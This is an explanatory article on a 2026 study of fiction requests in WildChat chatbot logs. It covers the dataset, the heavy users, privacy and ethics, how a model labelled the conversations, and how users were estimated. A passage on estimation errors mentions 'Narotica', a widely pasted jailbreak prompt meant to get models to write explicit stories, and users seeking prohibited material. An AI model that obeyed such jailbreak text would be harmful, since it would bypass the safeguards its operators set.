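# The 2026 study that found 2% of users behind 80% of ChatGPT's stories

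## What did the study look at, and what did it find?

In June 2026, three researchers at American universities posted *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), a study of people who ask ChatGPT for stories. They examined 573,453 English-language conversations with the models behind ChatGPT and found that 195,271 of them, about a third, contained a request for fiction. Of the estimated users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, or at least 156,000.

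The 2% is a share of the people who asked for fiction, so it leaves out everyone who used the chatbots only for code, homework or cover letters. The 80% is a share of chat sessions, each of which may contain one story, several, or none that was finished. The users are "estimated" because the data doesn't include names, so the researchers had to use scrambled network addresses to work out which sessions probably came from the same person. Press coverage in July left out most of these details. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Study Reveals 2% of Users Drove 80% of AI Stories* (2026) attributed the output to "creative accounts", although the chatbots in the study didn't require an account.

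### The authors and their question

Neel Gupta and Melanie Walsh work at the University of Washington's Information School, and Walsh also works in the university's English department. Maria Antoniak is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. According to her CV, she held a post from 2022 to 2024 at the Allen Institute for AI, which collected the conversations. She had already studied them for a 2024 paper on the personal details people disclose to chatbots, but she is not an author of the paper that introduced the collection.

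The three presented the work on 19 September 2025 at Purdue University in Indiana, at a conference on "Cultural AI" connected with the journal *Modern Fiction Studies*. In June 2026 they posted it on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers before journals publish them. *Modern Fiction Studies* has provisionally accepted it, probably for a special issue on "Cultural AI", though they name only the journal. The issue's two editors, Richard Jean So and Aarthi Vadde, commented on the draft. Elkins (2026), a literature professor at Kenyon College who spoke at the same conference, lists her article for that issue as due in summer 2027.

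The study appeared in a literary journal, which is unusual for an analysis of half a million chat logs and explains much of how the essay reads. In their *CFP* (call for papers), So and Vadde asked humanities scholars to go beyond criticism of the AI industry. They invited work that treats language models as objects of cultural study, and work that uses them to study literature. Gupta and colleagues do both. They had a language model sort the conversations, counted the results, and used the counts to argue about where fiction is heading. The counts deserve more trust than the argument, because anyone can check them using the labelled conversations and code that the team released. Gupta and colleagues call their claims about the future "theoretical provocations" and concede that for now they can only speculate.

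Gupta and colleagues asked, "Are readers using AI to generate fiction, too?" The "too" refers to writers, who had been the focus of nearly all the public discussion. The novelists Sheila Heti and Ben Lerner have included machine-generated prose in published work, and self-published authors on Amazon have reportedly used language models to write faster. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that publication of a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, had been cancelled over suspected AI use. In all of these cases, the text was meant for other people to read. Gupta and colleagues were looking for people who ask a machine for a story and read it themselves.

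Outsiders had found such people hard to study because chatbot companies keep their logs private. The study used WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that people let the Allen Institute record and publish in return for free use of a chatbot.

The authors answer yes to their question. I would be slightly more cautious, because the data show what people typed but very little about who they were. Calling them readers is an inference. Some may have been writers trying out a scene, and the authors suggest that others may have been friends inventing a story around one computer or players preparing for a tabletop game. The authors don't know why anyone wanted the fiction or who else saw it.

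### The terms

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Engineers train it on an enormous quantity of existing writing, including fiction, which is why it can imitate a screenplay or a romance novel. The prediction normally involves some chance, so the same request can produce a different story each time. ChatGPT is the chatbot that the company OpenAI built on such models. The people in this study used two families of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, through a website that Allen Institute researchers ran, not through OpenAI's own.

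A prompt is the text a user sends to the model, and a conversation is the whole session, from the first prompt to the last reply. Nearly every figure in the study is based on conversations, most of which are short. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports an average of about two and a half exchanges per conversation across all languages and subjects, and in roughly 59% of conversations the user sent one prompt, got one reply and left. Gupta and colleagues found that replies average 385 words, so the "stories" in the headlines are mostly about a page long. A typical piece of Harry Potter fanfiction runs to around 20,000 words.

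The study counted conversations, so someone who asked for ten versions of a scene in one session added one to the total, while someone who opened a new session for each version added ten. Some of the heaviest users opened a new session for each version.

The researchers defined "fiction" broadly, as anything imaginative, speculative or not based on real-world facts. This includes short stories, film scripts, invented worlds, alternate histories and "what if" questions about television characters. It does not include factual questions about existing novels or games.

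Fanfiction is fiction that uses characters or settings from existing works. The researchers' examples are Darth Vader fighting Goku, the hero of the Japanese *Dragon Ball* comics, and Sonic and Pikachu visiting Hogwarts. In roleplay, the user and the model each speak for a character and make up the scene together. Gupta and colleagues include roleplay under fiction but don't define it further.

Erotica is fiction meant to arouse. The researchers used the label "sexually explicit" for sexual acts and dialogue, heavy innuendo, and requests for erotic material that the chatbot refused. The label therefore measures what people asked for, which may be much more than what they got. One conversation can have several labels. For example, a sex scene between two video-game characters is both fanfiction and sexually explicit.

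People were posting large amounts of fanfiction online long before chatbots. Archive of Our Own, or AO3, is a non-profit website where fans share stories for free. According to Ellipsus, a company that makes writing software, it had nearly 15 million works in 2025. Writers on AO3 tag their stories in great detail, with the pair of characters who fall in love, the type of plot ("Enemies to Lovers" is a common one) and any sexual acts. Readers can combine tags to find a particular kind of story, but only if another person has already written it. They can also leave comments for the author, often while the author is still writing the story. Gupta and colleagues often refer to AO3 because many of the prompts they read look like a list of tags written out as a sentence.

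### The main results

- Fiction makes up 34% of the English-language conversations (195,271 of 573,453).
- About half of the fiction conversations (95,450, or 49%) are fanfiction.
- Over a quarter of the fiction conversations (52,231, or 27%) are sexually explicit.
- Heavy users repeat themselves. Among estimated users with at least two fiction conversations, the average repetition rate is 42%; among the top 2% of that same group, it is 69%.
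- One user stands out, with thousands of conversations that open on nearly the same childbirth scene, set in the world of a video game.

The repetition rate is roughly the share of a person's fiction conversations that open with a near-copy of a prompt that person has already used. Even the 42% rate is high, because it means that someone who came back for fiction was quite likely to make more or less the same request.

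The first three results are shares of conversations, so heavy users count for more in all of them. When the researchers kept only one conversation from each estimated user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. About a third of the chatbots' English conversations were fiction, but the typical user wanted something else. The 34% is therefore not the proportion of people who turn to ChatGPT for stories.

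Gupta and colleagues infer from the prompts that these users like familiar genres, repetition, quick results, and unusual combinations of story elements, which the users spell out at length. The researchers name two patterns of use. An "infinite story demander" asks for the same story, or a very similar one, over a long period, sometimes for months. A "story cycler" stays with one story for a while and then moves to another. The researchers suspect that these users enjoy the variations for their own sake, but acknowledge that some of the repetition may come from dissatisfied users trying again until the model gets the story right.

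The study's larger claim is about what happens to reading if the habit spreads. A novel normally connects at least two people, its writer and its reader. Gupta and colleagues describe a possible "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs a story and then reads it with no other human involved. They present this as something that AI may bring about. They do not say that everyone in the data fits the description, and they could not have shown it because they had no information on who shared what.

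### The age of the data

Zhao and colleagues collected the conversations between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, so the newest was more than two years old when the study appeared. In the full dataset, across all languages, about three-quarters of the conversations were with versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rest were with versions of GPT-4, the stronger model family.

OpenAI has long since replaced both. Its *Deprecations* page, which announces model retirements, lists shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for two of the three GPT-4 versions in the data and 23 October 2026 for the most recent of the GPT-3.5 versions. Even GPT-5, whose first version dates from August 2025, more than a year after the last of these conversations, is due to be shut down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model in its place.

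The age of the data matters more for some results than for others. The length of the replies, the quality of the prose, and what the chatbots refused to write all reflect the models of 2023 and 2024. The requests reflect the users more, but people also adapt their requests to what a model can do. Someone who could get only a page at a time had little reason to ask for a novel. Better models could have lowered the 2% of users' 80% share of the stories by drawing in many casual users, or raised it by giving the devoted ones more to do. The Allen Institute has kept collecting conversations and now offers a free chatbot that runs on GPT-5, but Gupta and colleagues used only the first release of the data.

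## Where did the conversations come from, and who were the users?

WildChat had two free chatbots, one for each family of models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, hosted them on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, datasets and small demonstration programs. Visitors needed no account and were less restricted than regular ChatGPT customers, whose accounts limited how many messages they could send in a given time. Before chatting, visitors had to agree twice to terms about the collection, use and sharing of their conversations. The second request, which Gupta and colleagues consider the clearer one, read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

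Each published conversation includes its date and time, the model that answered, a rough location (a country and often a state or region) and a hashed IP address. The hash is a scrambled version of the network address, which researchers can use to link conversations from the same connection. People share connections and move between them, so Gupta and colleagues merged addresses that seemed to belong to one person. The institute's later releases include WildChat-4.8M, which runs to 31 July 2025.

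### Why researchers need public logs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) write in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that chatbot companies keep their logs private because of competition and because the data is proprietary. They add that few outsiders can afford to run their own chatbot service. OpenAI and Anthropic publish summaries of how people use their products, but outsiders can't check them. Gupta and colleagues distrust these summaries because recent ones from both companies don't mention erotic content, though they acknowledge that the companies may have filed it under a broader heading.

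Outsiders can check results from WildChat, which makes it useful even to people with access to private logs. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) worked mainly with Microsoft's own records, which they couldn't release. They repeated the analysis on WildChat partly so that others could see how it worked.

The closest alternative is the dataset Zheng's team released. It holds a million conversations with 25 language models, which the team collected on its free website, Chatbot Arena, between April and August 2023. Gupta and colleagues chose not to use it because the site asks users to pick the better of two anonymous answers, which probably changes what people type. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models.

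That description is too sweeping, because the website also offered an ordinary chat with a single model, and the release includes those conversations. But Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and the largest share of the questions they examined was about coding and software. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, answered only about 15,000 of the million conversations, while a single version of Vicuna, a free model built by academics, answered nearly half. WildChat was therefore the better choice for a study of what people ask ChatGPT to write. In *WILDVIS*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who built a search tool covering both datasets, also noticed more creative writing in WildChat.

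### Who used the chatbots?

The data contain no ages, jobs or incomes, so any description of the users must be inferred from the conversations or from where and how the institute offered the chatbots.

The Allen Institute for AI describes the users as mainly developers and others connected to the IT sector. It inferred this from who visits Hugging Face and didn't ask users their occupation. The institute also warns that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a service that requires registration.

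Gupta and colleagues guess that the users may have been more technically literate and more "online" than average. They suggest that some may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and that others may have come to push the models towards explicit or prohibited material. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suggest that users may also have wanted to avoid being banned by OpenAI. Breaking OpenAI's rules on its own website risks a ban, whereas WildChat requests reached OpenAI through the Allen Institute's chatbots.

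*Trust No Bot* also has some evidence on the mix of users. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort 5,000 English-language WildChat conversations by task, taking only one from each hashed address. The most common task was explanation, followed by looking up information, writing code, editing text and generating stories. In another sample of 1,000 conversations, drawn without the one-per-address limit, stories came first. The researchers concluded that particular "power users" were behind the demand for stories, two years before Gupta and colleagues measured how concentrated that demand was.

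So the typical visitor looks like someone who would come across a chatbot on a programmers' website, while the people who wanted story after story were a small group with different habits. Fear of a ban could explain why someone in that group took erotica to WildChat, but nearly three-quarters of the fiction conversations aren't sexually explicit. A free service with loose limits would suit anyone who wanted hundreds of stories, whatever they were about.

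### How unusual were they?

Hicke and Tomlinson made the most direct attempt to measure how much WildChat's users differ from those of an ordinary chatbot. They compared them with users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot Microsoft built into its search engine. They took conversations from Copilot's English-language version between April and September 2024 and excluded anyone who had also used it in the first three months of that year, so that most of the remaining users would be new to it.

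They then sampled by activity, drawing about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to a group with 50 days or more. That gave them 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations. They chose this method because a plain random sample would have included far fewer heavy users, too few to study. For WildChat, they treated each hashed address as a user.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each conversation by the user's purpose and by subject. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat's users with light and heavy Copilot users using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero when they are identical. For purpose, the divergence was 0.34 between WildChat and light Copilot users and 0.26 between WildChat and heavy ones. For subject, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat's users were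 therefore closer to Copilot's heavy users, though not very close to either group.

Light and heavy users differ in their subjects. In this table, light users were active on one to ten days and heavy users on 26 or more.

| Share of conversations | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
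| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even people who used WildChat on only a few days went there for creative writing about six times as often as light Copilot users did. (The 21.6% is not comparable with the fiction study's one-per-user figure of 7.1%, because Hicke and Tomlinson's category includes poems, songs and editing, and their data weren't limited to English.)

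Hicke and Tomlinson measured which tasks WildChat users brought to the chatbot. They conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use of AI and contains too many "power users", meaning people who behave like Copilot's most active customers. Gupta and colleagues cite this finding as evidence of "a particular dominance of power users" in WildChat. That phrase could easily suggest that a few people produced most of the conversations, but the finding is about tasks and does not independently support the claim that 2% of the people asking for fiction produced more than 80% of it.

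Copilot is also an odd comparison for ChatGPT because it sat inside a search engine. At the start of the period, 62% of its users' tasks were simple factual look-ups. Some of the gap between the two datasets must come from the difference between a search engine and a general chatbot. The comparison shows that WildChat's users differed from Bing's, but only OpenAI's own logs could show how much they differed from ChatGPT's.

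The most important limitation for the fiction study is Hicke and Tomlinson's filtering. To exclude shared networks, such as a university's, they dropped every hashed address with more than 161 conversations and any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the data. It would also have removed the person who requested thousands of childbirth scenes, unless those conversations were spread over a great many addresses, and probably other devoted users too.

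The absence of the heaviest users may explain why the table shows the remaining heavy WildChat users doing less creative writing than the light ones. *Trust No Bot* and *AI Fiction in the Wild* would both lead one to expect the reverse.

With that exception, the comparison applies to the release Gupta and colleagues used. Hicke and Tomlinson based their main results on conversations from before September 2024, and the first release covers most of that period. Their warning about ordinary visitors holds for both, so the shares in the fiction study describe WildChat and shouldn't be read as estimates for ChatGPT as a whole.

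Hicke and Tomlinson also found that Copilot's most active users behaved differently from the rest in their earliest conversations, and that individual habits changed little afterwards. The same may be true of WildChat's heavy fiction users, in which case most of them arrived already wanting stories. But the researchers tracked only broad categories of use, and they couldn't reliably follow individuals in WildChat.

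### Were some of the users programs?

A free chatbot with no registration also appeals to people who want to run thousands of requests through a script. To look for this, Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as "templated" if its first 500 characters exactly matched those of at least 99 others. They found 774 templates, which made up 39% of their copy of WildChat-4.8M. (Their counts imply that this copy held about 3.2 million conversations, not the 4.8 million its name suggests.) The most common template appeared about 200,000 times and told the model to act as an AI called Zexy in a group chat for Blockman Go, a gaming app. Others were for translating recipes from English to French or checking whether a text was a job advertisement.

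The 39% figure doesn't apply to the fiction study. Nine of the ten most common templates appeared in bursts after September 2024, at least four months after the first release ended, so Hicke and Tomlinson left the later period out of their main results. They kept the templated conversations from the earlier period, but checked that removing them made no significant difference to the trends they reported.

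The exception among the ten is a long instruction for the model to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. It appears more than 145,000 times in the later version. Deng and colleagues had already noticed a separate cluster of such requests when they mapped the first million conversations, so the release used in the fiction study contains some formulaic traffic. How much of it came from scripts is unknown; people also copied popular instructions from each other and pasted them in by hand.

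The same problem affects the fiction. An exact-match test can't distinguish a program from a person who pastes in the same long opening a hundred times because they love the scene, and Hicke and Tomlinson took this kind of repetition as a sign of automation. The median opening prompt in the fiction subset is 103 words, or roughly 500 to 600 characters, so many of the requests are long enough to qualify.

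Users' later behavior is better evidence of whether they were people or scripts. The heaviest fiction user often restarted from an identical prompt but usually revised it at some point and worked in part of an earlier reply, which a simple script wouldn't do. Another user reworded a time-travel story over several days, adding a character in one version and a magical scarf in another. Both look like people. But Gupta and colleagues describe only a few users this closely, and a handful of automated accounts among the top 2% could noticeably change that group's share of the conversations.

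### What did the users give away?

WildChat's makers ran an automatic filter over the conversations to remove names, email addresses and other identifying details. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested the filter by running a commercial detection program over samples of the filtered text. They found some kind of personal information in more than 70% of the conversations.

That number overstates the privacy risk, because most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and names in a story may be invented. But the researchers also found real people's details, including a genuine passport number and working email addresses. Some users had pasted in private messages from work, or code containing access keys to online services.

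Nearly 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject that the detection program wasn't designed to catch, such as drug use or sexual preferences. The researchers singled out erotic stories as a neglected risk. A request for one can reveal a great deal about the person making it even if it contains no names, so a filter for names and numbers won't remove that information. The same users often made such requests repeatedly.

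Before publishing, Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's makers about the additional information they had found. According to Gupta and colleagues, the makers then took steps to remove it. Antoniak worked on both papers, so the fiction team knew about the problem from the start. Removing information from a dataset doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Hashed addresses create a further risk, because they link all the conversations that came from one connection. Deng and colleagues, who include several of WildChat's makers, have a public search tool in which clicking on a hashed address brings up every conversation linked to it. To show how well the tool worked, they searched for a phrase from an example in *Trust No Bot* and found the original conversation at once, even though that paper had changed names and other details in its examples. In another test, they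 found a user who seemed to work for an immigration firm and had pasted in personal information about clients, who had not themselves agreed to share it.

### Was it right to study them?

Gupta and colleagues did not seek approval from the University of Washington's institutional review board, the committee that assesses the risks of research on human beings before it begins. They explain in a footnote that the data was already public. In the main text, they also argue that the users had explicitly consented, that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", and that the public urgently needs to know what people do with these tools. They admit that some risk may remain, and that many users may not have read the agreement or understood what it implied.

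The defence is persuasive as a justification for counting requests for fiction. Counting them leaves no one worse off, and a user who agrees to publication has little reason to object to being included in a total. Without public logs, the only figures would be those that companies choose to release.

It is weaker for the portraits of individuals. A user can agree that "my data may be published" without expecting scholars to reconstruct eleven months of their requests, note the hours at which they made them, and print long passages word for word. From any of those passages, a curious reader can use the hashed address to find the rest of that person's history. The team's public labels and its website for browsing the fiction make this easier. The stories were already public, but they were scattered through a million conversations. Because the users had left no contact details, nobody could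 ask them whether they minded. The press later singled out one of these users.

Hicke and Tomlinson worked under stricter rules because they were handling private records. Microsoft's reviewers approved their study, and they reported only figures that combined data from more than 200 people. A fiction study under the same rule would have lost much of its value. It could have reported how often people repeat requests, but it couldn't have shown what those requests look like or how a user changes them from day to day.

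Gupta and colleagues could have paraphrased more or left out exact times. A review board might well have approved the study as it stands, or ruled that public data was outside its scope. But if they had asked one, someone with no stake in the paper would at least have considered how much to quote.

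## How did the researchers decide which conversations were fiction?

Gupta and colleagues had 573,453 conversations, too many to read, so they searched for requests for fiction automatically. They tried a keyword search, found it too crude, and used a language model instead. The model picked out the 195,271 conversations that the study counts as fiction.

### The keyword search

The team first searched for conversations in which a user's prompt contained "story", "dialogue", "script" or "scene", and found 200,334, or 35% of the total.

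The search wrongly includes some conversations and misses others. A "script" is also a short computer program, and these chatbots were on a website for programmers. Many people ask for fiction without using any of the four words. The heaviest user in the study wrote prompts as lines of dialogue, each starting with a character's name, and the passage Gupta and colleagues print from one of these prompts contains none of the keywords.

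The language model later found almost the same amount of fiction, 34%, but the totals match mostly by coincidence. The authors report in a footnote that the two methods overlapped by only about 50%. They don't define the overlap. If it means that half of each method's list also appears on the other's, the methods disagreed about roughly 200,000 conversations. If it means that half of all the conversations found by either method appear on both lists, a third of each list is missing from the other.

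### The word list

Before using the model, the team removed conversations containing any of about two dozen terms that suggested non-fiction. Most came from programming ("python", "github", "debug"), and others from job applications, coursework and online selling ("cover letter", "multiple choice", "etsy"). This presumably saved money, since labelling the remaining conversations still took several days and cost almost $1,000. The term "midjourney" also removed formulaic requests for image-generator prompts, which the model might otherwise have counted as imaginative writing.

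But the list also includes "email", "apply for" and "python", and a character in a story can receive an email, apply for a job or find a python. The software removed conversations containing these words before they reached the model. If it matched strings of letters rather than whole words, "seo" (search engine optimisation) would also have removed any story that mentioned Seoul.

Gupta and colleagues don't report how many conversations the list removed, or how many of those were fiction. The list can only have lowered the fiction count, but it may have done so unevenly. If one user opened a thousand conversations with the same scene, a mention of an email in that scene would remove them all.

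### What the model had to decide

The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, not the GPT-4o-mini that Hicke and Tomlinson used. It received the first three exchanges of each conversation and gave separate true-or-false answers on whether the user had asked for fiction, fanfiction, and sexually explicit material. Most WildChat conversations have three exchanges or fewer, so the cut-off should have mattered little, although a chat that turned into a story after the third exchange would not have been counted.

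The prompt gave the study's broad definition of fiction, which covers anything imaginative or speculative, followed by one worked example from WildChat. In it, a user asked, "What if Arya was a Lady?" Arya Stark is a girl in *Game of Thrones* who prefers sword fighting to the life expected of a noblewoman. The chatbot replied with a paragraph saying that she would have to learn sewing and dancing and marry into a powerful family, and would probably rebel. The prompt labeled this exchange as fiction and fanfiction, but not sexually explicit.

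The authors chose this example because they wanted to find fiction in unexpected forms, and it isn't an obvious "Write me a story about X" request. But the reply has no scene or dialogue, and it reads more like a post on a fan forum than a story. So the only worked example pointed the model towards counting speculation about a character as fiction. One of the two short examples of fanfiction elsewhere in the prompt, "What if Darth Vader fought Goku?", has the same form. The authors also instructed the model, "If unsure, err on the side of inclusiveness."

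### How well did the labels match human judgement?

The three authors each read and labelled the same 300 randomly chosen conversations. They first checked how often they agreed, using a measure called Cohen's kappa.

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose that one conversation in ten is sexually explicit. Two people who each applied the label to a random tenth of the conversations, without reading any of them, would still agree 82% of the time, because they would usually both say no. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from actual agreement and dividing the result by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

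kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The authors averaged 0.90 for fiction, 0.82 for fanfiction and 0.80 for explicit material across the three pairs of readers. If about a tenth of the sample was explicit, a kappa of 0.80 means that two readers agreed on about 96% of the 300 conversations and differed on about 11.

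The two measures can give quite different impressions. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had two AI models label WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had failed its user. When the models worked directly from the transcripts, they agreed 86% of the time, which sounds good, but their kappa was only 0.62. After Potts and Sudhof changed the procedure, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84.

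By that standard, the fiction team's scores are high. But they come from three people who had designed the categories together, so outsiders might disagree with them about what counts as fiction.

The authors then settled on a consensus label for each conversation and compared it with the model's answer. They report precision, the share of the model's "fiction" labels that were right, and recall, the share of conversations with a consensus label of fiction that the model also labelled as fiction. A model that labelled everything as fiction would have perfect recall and poor precision.

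| Label | Agreement between authors (kappa) | Precision of the model | Recall of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Fanfiction | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

About 3% of the conversations the model labelled as fiction weren't fiction, and it missed about 6% of the conversations that were. Some of the misses were borderline, such as a request for a character profile of Pamela Anderson, a real actress. The model missed almost a third of the explicit material. In all three rows recall is lower than precision, so by the authors' own standard the model did not over-count, even though it was told to include doubtful cases.

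Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they labelled the 300 conversations before seeing the model's answers. Seeing them first could have nudged the human labels towards the model's.

### Correcting the counts

The scores allow a rough correction. Multiplying the model's count by precision takes out the conversations it labelled wrongly, and dividing by recall adds back the ones it missed. For fiction, this gives:

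195,271 × 0.97 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 201,500

That raises fiction's share of the English conversations from 34% to about 35%, so errors of this kind hardly affect the headline.

They matter more for explicit material. The model labelled 57,724 conversations as sexually explicit, including about 5,500 that it did not count as fiction. The correction gives:

57,724 × 0.84 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 70,300

The share rises from 10% of the English conversations to about 12%, which supports Gupta and colleagues' statement that their figure is probably too low. But the new figure is very uncertain, because at a rate of one in ten, only about 30 of the 300 hand-checked conversations would have been explicit.

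The authors don't publish the exact numbers. The smallest whole numbers that fit both scores are 39 conversations that the authors labeled explicit and 32 that the model did, with 27 in common. If those are right, the whole correction depends on 12 conversations that the model missed and five that it wrongly included. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 56,000 to 88,000, which barely includes the original count. For fiction, with about 100 examples in the sample, the equivalent range is only about 33% to 37% of all English conversations.

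Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 300 conversations were unrelated. Heavy users produced most of the fiction, so most of the fiction in a random sample also comes from them, and some of it will be near-copies of the same prompt. The model is likely to label near-copies the same way. If it mislabels a scene that one user requested thousands of times, it may repeat the error each time, while a sample of 300 might include only a few of those conversations or none.

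The sample also gives less evidence of how well the model labelled everyone else's conversations. The model's 97% precision would be lower in the one-per-user sample, where only 7.1% of conversations are labelled fiction. The scores imply that the model mistook about 1.5% of the non-fiction for fiction. At that rate, roughly a fifth of the conversations labelled fiction in the one-per-user sample would be mistakes.

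*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, including Antoniak and Walsh, took more care over this. The team used a model to look for story requests in the larger WildChat-4.8M. They chose 100 prompts for hand-checking using hashed addresses, which kept the heaviest users from dominating, and didn't show the human readers the model's answers. The model found every story request in the sample, but only 78% of the prompts it labelled as story requests were story requests. The model and definition differed from those in the earlier study, so the lower score can't be attributed entirely to the fairer sample.

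### Would a narrower definition change the results?

The validation shows that o4-mini mostly applied the definition as the authors would have, but not whether "what if" questions should count as fiction. Estimates of how much creative writing WildChat contains vary widely with how the category is defined. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, Zhao and colleagues put 61.9% of the English ones under "assisting/creative writing", a label that seems to cover help with almost any kind of text.

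Deshmukh and colleagues, by contrast, counted only requests for characters, events, dialogue or scenes "in a narrative form", and told their model to leave out roleplay and character descriptions. They found that 10.8% of prompts were requests for a story.

Comparing the original 34% with 10.8% doesn't isolate the effect of a strict definition, because the data and methods also differed. Deshmukh and colleagues counted individual prompts rather than conversations, and their data included the later period in which Hicke and Tomlinson found huge bursts of templated requests. They also dropped prompts of fewer than 20 words, which would have removed the question about Arya under any definition.

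Their model also didn't follow the stricter definition exactly. The team had a second model label the format of each story request, and it marked some as roleplay. Those requests account for about 9% of the prompt edits the team later studied.

*Trust No Bot* is a fairer test because it used the same release as the fiction study. Mireshghallah and colleagues sorted conversations into 21 tasks, with separate categories for stories and scripts, songs and poems, roleplay, brainstorming and character descriptions. They later discarded the character description labels because GPT-4 got too many of them wrong. Stories and scripts still came first when the researchers put no limit on heavy users. So people used these chatbots for fiction on a large scale even if "what if" questions aren't counted, but the figure of "about a third" depends on the broad definition, and nobody has published a count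 for the same conversations under a stricter one.

The concentration among heavy users would probably also hold if speculative questions weren't counted as fiction, though the figure might not be exactly 80%. The most prolific users whom Gupta and colleagues quote were clearly asking for stories and scenes. Dropping speculative questions would mostly affect people who asked one or two of them, and could make the remaining fiction even more concentrated. The finding that heavy users repeat themselves is even less likely to change, because the researchers measured repetition by comparing the wording of opening prompts.

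The claim that about half of the fiction is fanfiction is more open to dispute. The study counts a question about what would happen to a television character as fanfiction, and the only worked example in the prompt was such a question. A reader who thinks fanfiction has to be a story would get a lower number, but can't tell from the published scores how much lower.

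## What does "2% of users, 80% of stories" mean?

Gupta and colleagues counted how many of their 195,271 fiction conversations came from each user. IBTimes UK reported the result under the headline "2% of Users Drove 80% of AI Stories". Here "users" must mean estimated users who asked for fiction, and "stories" must mean conversations. The headline also calls the work a "ChatGPT Study", but these people used ChatGPT's models through research chatbots on Hugging Face, not through ChatGPT itself.

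A caption in the same article mentions "millions of historical ChatGPT logs", though the study covered 573,453 conversations. The games news site Automaton came closer, calculating that roughly 200 people were responsible for over 150,000 "fiction prompts". But that figure counts conversations, each of which may contain many prompts. A more accurate headline would be that about 200 people started four-fifths of the English fiction conversations on a free research chatbot.

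### Who counts as a user?

WildChat has no accounts, so the researchers used hashed IP addresses to estimate the number of users. The fiction conversations came from 12,947 addresses, but someone who chatted at home, in a café and at the library would appear as three. To correct for this, the researchers merged two addresses whenever both were in the same state or region and very similar prompts of more than 30 characters had come from each. That left 10,082 estimated users, 22% fewer than the original address count.

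To find similar prompts, a program turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A clustering method called DBSCAN then grouped prompts whose numbers were close together. Addresses can be merged in chains. Suppose addresses A, B and C are all in Texas. If A and B sent near-copies of one prompt, and B and C sent near-copies of another, all three count as one user, even if A and C never sent similar prompts.

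The 10,082 "Total Estimated Users" in the study must be only the people who asked for fiction, not everyone who chatted in English. Zhao and colleagues counted 204,736 addresses in the full dataset, and about half of its conversations are in English. If 10,082 people had produced all 573,453 English conversations, they would have averaged 57 each, but the average in the full dataset is about five per address.

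There were probably about 100,000 English-language users, half of 204,736, and at most about 142,000. The upper limit comes from the one-per-user sample, in which 7.1% of the conversations were fiction. Only people who had asked for fiction could supply those conversations, so the 10,082 fiction users must make up at least 7.1% of all English-language users. The top 2% of fiction users, 202 people, were therefore about 0.2% of everyone who chatted in English.

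### How wrong could the estimates be?

Some errors make fiction look more concentrated than it was. Students in a hall of residence can appear as one very busy user, and so can customers of a VPN, which hides their own addresses behind a shared one.

Popular prompts cause the same problem, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Zhao and colleagues found that many users had pasted in prompts that circulate online and are meant to get around the models' rules. One of these, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times from 211 addresses. It consists of several hundred words of instructions for writing explicit stories, followed by the user's own scenario. If two people in California pasted it, the merging rule would probably have treated them as one person, even if their scenarios differed. By default, the program that compares the prompts uses only about the first 200 words, so it might leave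 out the scenario.

Other errors make usage look less concentrated than it is. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, probably because their internet connection had changed. A heavy user whose address keeps changing counts as several lighter ones unless similar prompts link the addresses. The addresses also stay separate if the user travels to another state or chooses a VPN server in another country.

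The rule therefore works best for people who repeat themselves. It counts someone who sends the same scene from five addresses in one state as one heavy user, but may count them as five moderate users if they ask for something new each time. This could exaggerate the link between heavy use and repetition, because repeated prompts helped determine who counted as a heavy user.

WildChat records details of the user's browser and preferred languages with each conversation. These details might have reduced the errors by helping to separate people who shared an address, since Zhao and colleagues say they rarely change and usually depend on the device. Gupta and colleagues don't mention using them. They also don't report what share of stories came from the top 2% of unmerged addresses, which would be the simplest way to show how much the merging matters.

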